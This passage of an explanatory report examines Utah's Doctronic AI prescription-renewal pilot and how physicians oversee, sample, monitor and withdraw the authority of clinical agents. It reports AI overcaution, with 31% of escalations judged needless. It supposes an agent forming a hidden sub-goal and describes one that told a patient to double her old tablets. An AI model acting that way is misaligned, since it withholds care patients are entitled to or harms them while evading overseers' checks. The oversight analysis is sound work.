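Utah is testing staged authority with real patients. In October 2025, the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a medical chatbot company, and the service went live in January 2026. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* suspends enforcement of some licensing rules for 12 months so the AI can renew prescriptions. The AI can't start a drug or change a dose, so its job is much narrower than the heart-failure agent's.

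A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or prescription label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed drugs. It then asks her whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and blood tests. If everything fits its guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If not, it sends the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician's review.

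The list has about 190 drugs and excludes controlled substances and injections. The version attached to the agreement includes sacubitril/valsartan, spironolactone, several beta-blockers and two SGLT2 inhibitors, so the woman in the heart-failure example could in principle renew all four of her drugs through the chatbot.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
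| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterward |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a lighter second phase in which the company checks only 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires review of every case.

The state has since made it harder to leave phase one. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions of any kind. Now each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is an improvement, because 250 renewals of mostly blood pressure tablets would be little evidence of how well the system handles blood thinners. The state also removed two drugs, the sedative butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide.

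Doctronic's agreement lists which results to measure but sets no passing score. A similar Utah pilot run by Legion Health requires physician agreement with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report them as percentages, which the table converts to cases per 1,000 requests.

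| Result | Reported share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% | 720 |
| First physician agreed with the renewal | 91% of those | 655 |
| First or second physician agreed | 97% of those | 698 |
| AI escalated the case | 28% | 280 |
| Physician found the escalation too cautious | 31% of those | 87 |

The 97% figure is biased upward because a second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could only turn disagreements into agreements. A second physician might have questioned some of the 655 renewals that the first approved. Even 97% would fall short of the standard Utah set for Legion Health, although the two pilots may define agreement differently.

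The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, which had an interest in the result. Even independent reviewers often miss errors in AI advice, and when the physician makes the same mistake as the AI, it counts here as agreement. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. But the second reviews that Fierce Healthcare describes covered only disputed cases, so they don't show how often two physicians reviewing independently would agree on ordinary ones.

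When the first physician didn't approve a renewal, it was because they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI's main weakness may therefore have been missing information about the patient rather than poor reasoning.

No serious harm was reported in about the first three months, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, but the office judged the safeguards would protect typical users.

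An independent review could settle some of these doubts. In March, a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, summarized in Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), objected that nobody had planned one. Utah has since started a third-party evaluation that includes checking the data Doctronic reported.

The pilot was still in phase one in July 2026, when Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The pilot's first term ended in October. On December 1, Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot as still running, which suggests that the state extended it. It is unclear whether any group of drugs has left phase one.

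### The medical board's objection

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. They had learned about the pilot only after it went live. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated or inadequate treatment for months or years. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) also rejects the idea that renewal is a low-risk administrative task.

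The board's point applies to heart failure. Renewing half the target dose of sacubitril/valsartan for 90 days matches the last prescription and would probably cause no trouble that week, but it leaves the patient undertreated for longer. A reviewer who checked only whether the renewal was safe would record agreement with the AI.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every refill, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that medical professionals had vetted it before launch and that the state could change or cancel it. This is a good answer for phase one, but it doesn't show that the later phases will be safe, because physician review of every refill ends with phase one. Perrone reports that none of the pilot's five overseers is a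 doctor. The state has since formed a working group with the board.

Critics also objected that the AI can renew a drug without seeing the patient's medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs she collected, but not her latest potassium result or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. In May, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered three options:

- require access to the record, or a free telehealth visit instead
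- recommend one or the other, and note the reason if the patient declines
- change nothing

The office chose the middle option, arguing that conventional renewals also often happen without a full record. Utah pharmacists, for example, can give an emergency refill without contacting the prescriber, and busy clinics often approve refill requests with little review. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The office conceded that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats.

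The office's argument also relies on the drug list, which it says already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list attached to the agreement includes spironolactone and sacubitril/valsartan, which both require potassium and kidney tests. The office had some drugs removed before launch, but it doesn't name these two among them. The memorandum also proposes requiring blood tests for three drugs that prevent clots and for the diuretic chlorthalidone. Requiring a recent potassium result for the two heart-failure drugs would follow the same logic, and would exclude fewer patients than requiring a full record.

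Utah may soon define review more strictly. Nonalgorithmic describes a November 24 draft law that counts review as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output before it reaches the patient and can change or reject it. Checking a sample or reviewing afterward would not count, nor would review by a clinician with too many cases or too little time. By that definition, only phase one of the Doctronic pilot has meaningful review. The draft would still permit systems that act without such review, but only under temporary agreements like Doctronic's.

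### What a 10% sample misses

Suppose an AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes a serious error in one of every 500. A physician reviews 100 of the renewals, chosen at random. The chance that her sample contains at least one error is:

1 − (1 − 1/500)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

Her sample would contain no serious errors in 82% of months, although an average of two patients a month receive a seriously wrong renewal. With a 5% sample, the chance of including an error in a month would fall to about 10%. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, she would have to review about 1,500 renewals. At 100 a month, that would take 15 months, during which the AI would make about 30 serious errors. These figures assume that she recognizes every error she reviews. If she recognizes only 70%, her chance of finding one in a month drops from 18% to 13%.

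Sampling is better at detecting a large deterioration. If the error rate rose to one in 50, a sample of 100 would include at least one error 87% of the time.

The physician can also improve her chances of catching an error without reviewing more cases. Suppose half the errors occur in the riskiest 100 renewals, such as those for blood thinners or for patients who have just left the hospital. If she reviews 70 of these and 30 of the other 900, the chance that her sample includes an error rises from 18% to 52%. The 30 lower-risk cases are still worth reviewing, because the clinic may be wrong about which renewals are riskiest.

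### Loosening a cautious agent

Doctronic's physicians judged 31% of the AI's escalations too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The state, however, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, in a data sheet quoted by TechTarget.

There is a case for loosening the limits on an agent like this, because at the reported rates, 87 of every 1,000 patients went to a physician when they didn't need to. The case is stronger for the heart-failure agent, because excessive caution leaves patients undertreated. But as with defibrillator settings, showing that looser limits are safer would require a randomized comparison.

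The share of needless escalations doesn't show whether a looser rule would be better. Of the 280 escalations per 1,000 requests, physicians judged about 193 appropriate. Suppose that under a looser rule the agent approves 60 of the 87 requests it had escalated needlessly, but also 10 of the 193 it had escalated appropriately. Sixty patients would get their drugs sooner, but ten would miss a check they needed. The change would be worthwhile only if a missed check did less than six times as much harm as a needless wait.

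Needless escalations are also easier to notice than wrong approvals. A physician reviews the escalated cases, but once the AI renews prescriptions without prior review, she will never see most of its wrong approvals. If developers adjust the system whenever someone complains, it will tend to become more permissive. Doctronic may have a financial reason to loosen it too, since escalated cases take up physician time. Utah says it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by escalating less.

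A fairer test would run the looser version in shadow mode on the same requests as the current version. Independent physicians would review the cases where the two versions disagree, without knowing which version made which decision. If the looser version did well, it could start with one group of drugs, and a physician would approve the renewals that the current version would have escalated.

### When the agent itself changes

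Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which vendors make significant changes to a tool after its adoption without the original level of scrutiny. Utah's agreement with Doctronic could allow this. Its phases are defined by the number of patients or prescriptions, not by software version, and regular updates are expected under its safety plan. The trust that physicians gave the old model could carry over to a new one introduced in phase three.

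For software regulated as a medical device, the FDA has a tool called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. With a plan, the FDA reviews a set of future changes along with the original device, and the company can then make those changes without another submission. The plan has three parts:

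- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for making and testing it, including the data, the passing scores and how users will receive the update
- an assessment of its benefits and risks, including how it might interact with other changes

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. A plan for the heart-failure agent could cover support for a new blood pressure cuff or retraining the part that reads laboratory reports, but probably not permission to treat a different disease.

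Such a plan can include changes that software makes automatically, but somebody has to specify them beforehand. This works well for parts of an agent with a fixed job, such as a dose table, but less well for the general-purpose model that does the planning. If another company supplies that model, the agent's developer may not know what changed in a new version. The developer could require the new version to pass tests, but those tests would cover only behavior that somebody thought to test, and the new version might set sub-goals that the old one never did. The clinic should therefore keep using the old version until the new one has been through shadow mode.

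A plan also doesn't cover what the agent does between updates. Revising a patient's treatment or adding a note about her doesn't change the device in the regulatory sense, so the clinic has to control those decisions with its own limits. The plan matters only where the FDA acts as regulator. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signaled it doesn't intend to intervene in Utah's pilot.

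An agent's performance can also get worse without an update, because patients, data or medical practice change. This is called drift. For example, if a laboratory switched to a potassium test that reads 0.2 higher than the old one, the agent would postpone more dose increases for no medical reason.

| What the clinic monitors | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming data, such as average potassium and missing readings | New kinds of patients, or a changed laboratory test | A change in the model |
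| The agent's answers to a fixed set of old cases, repeated weekly | A change in the model | A change in the patients |
| The agent's decisions, such as the share of increases it postpones | A change in its behavior from any cause | Whether the new behavior is better or worse |
| Reviewed samples, complaints and hospital admissions | Actual errors and harm | Rare errors, and harm that takes months to appear |

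Decisions usually give the earliest warning because there are so many of them. Suppose the heart-failure agent considers 267 dose increases a week and normally postpones 10%, or about 27. With only chance variation, the weekly number would almost always fall between 12 and 41 (three standard deviations either way). If the agent postpones 50, somebody should find out why. The cause might be a new laboratory test, or the agent might have adopted a sub-goal of keeping potassium below 5.0. Drift monitoring is therefore one of the few safeguards that could reveal a hidden sub-goal without anyone reading the agent's plan.

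Each week, the clinic should compare the agent's behavior with its behavior in its first months as well as in recent weeks. If the clinic compares only with the previous month, an agent that becomes slightly more cautious every month may never trigger an alarm.

### Taking authority back

Utah's newer pilots, which let AI diagnose and treat a few conditions such as mild acne, have clearer rules for withdrawing autonomy. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's FAQ, two physicians must approve every AI prescription at first. A company can apply to have physicians review prescriptions later only if, across hundreds of cases, they have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time and it has missed no hard stops. The company must tell regulators about any severe adverse event, critical failure or data breach within 24 hours. That report immediately pauses autonomous operation, and physicians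 go back to reviewing every case.

With an automatic rule like this, staff don't have to argue for a pause during an emergency. But physicians must be available to review. The heart-failure clinic would need about nine hours of their time a week, which it may not have if it has reassigned its reviewers.

A clinic that makes hundreds of dose changes a week can't withdraw all of an agent's authority after every serious error. At one serious error in 500 changes, an agent that makes 267 changes a week would make a serious error about every two weeks and spend most of its time under full review. The clinic could instead pause only the affected task until somebody finds the cause, and withdraw wider authority when serious errors become more frequent than chance would explain, but both steps depend on somebody noticing the errors. Six or more serious errors in 1,000 dose changes would occur only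 about 2% of the time if the true rate were one in 500, but 93% of the time if it were one in 100.

Sometimes an agent's authority should shrink before anything goes wrong. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* proposes linking an agent's authority to how much capacity remains to correct a mistake in a particular patient's care. That capacity depends on the patient's physical reserves and on whether staff can step in and have enough information to do so. If a patient's kidney function is falling and a holiday weekend is coming, the agent might lose permission on Friday to raise her spironolactone dose and regain it on Tuesday. Meanwhile, it would keep monitoring her, tracking unfinished tasks and alerting staff.

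Before restoring an agent's authority after an error, the clinic should test the agent in a recreation of the situation that caused the error. Suppose the developer has fixed the agent that told a patient to take two of her old tablets while her cardiologist was on leave. A month of harmless messages is weak evidence that the fix works if no cardiologist was away that month. The clinic could give the agent a simulated patient who is one step short of her target dose, with nobody available to sign the order, and see what it does.
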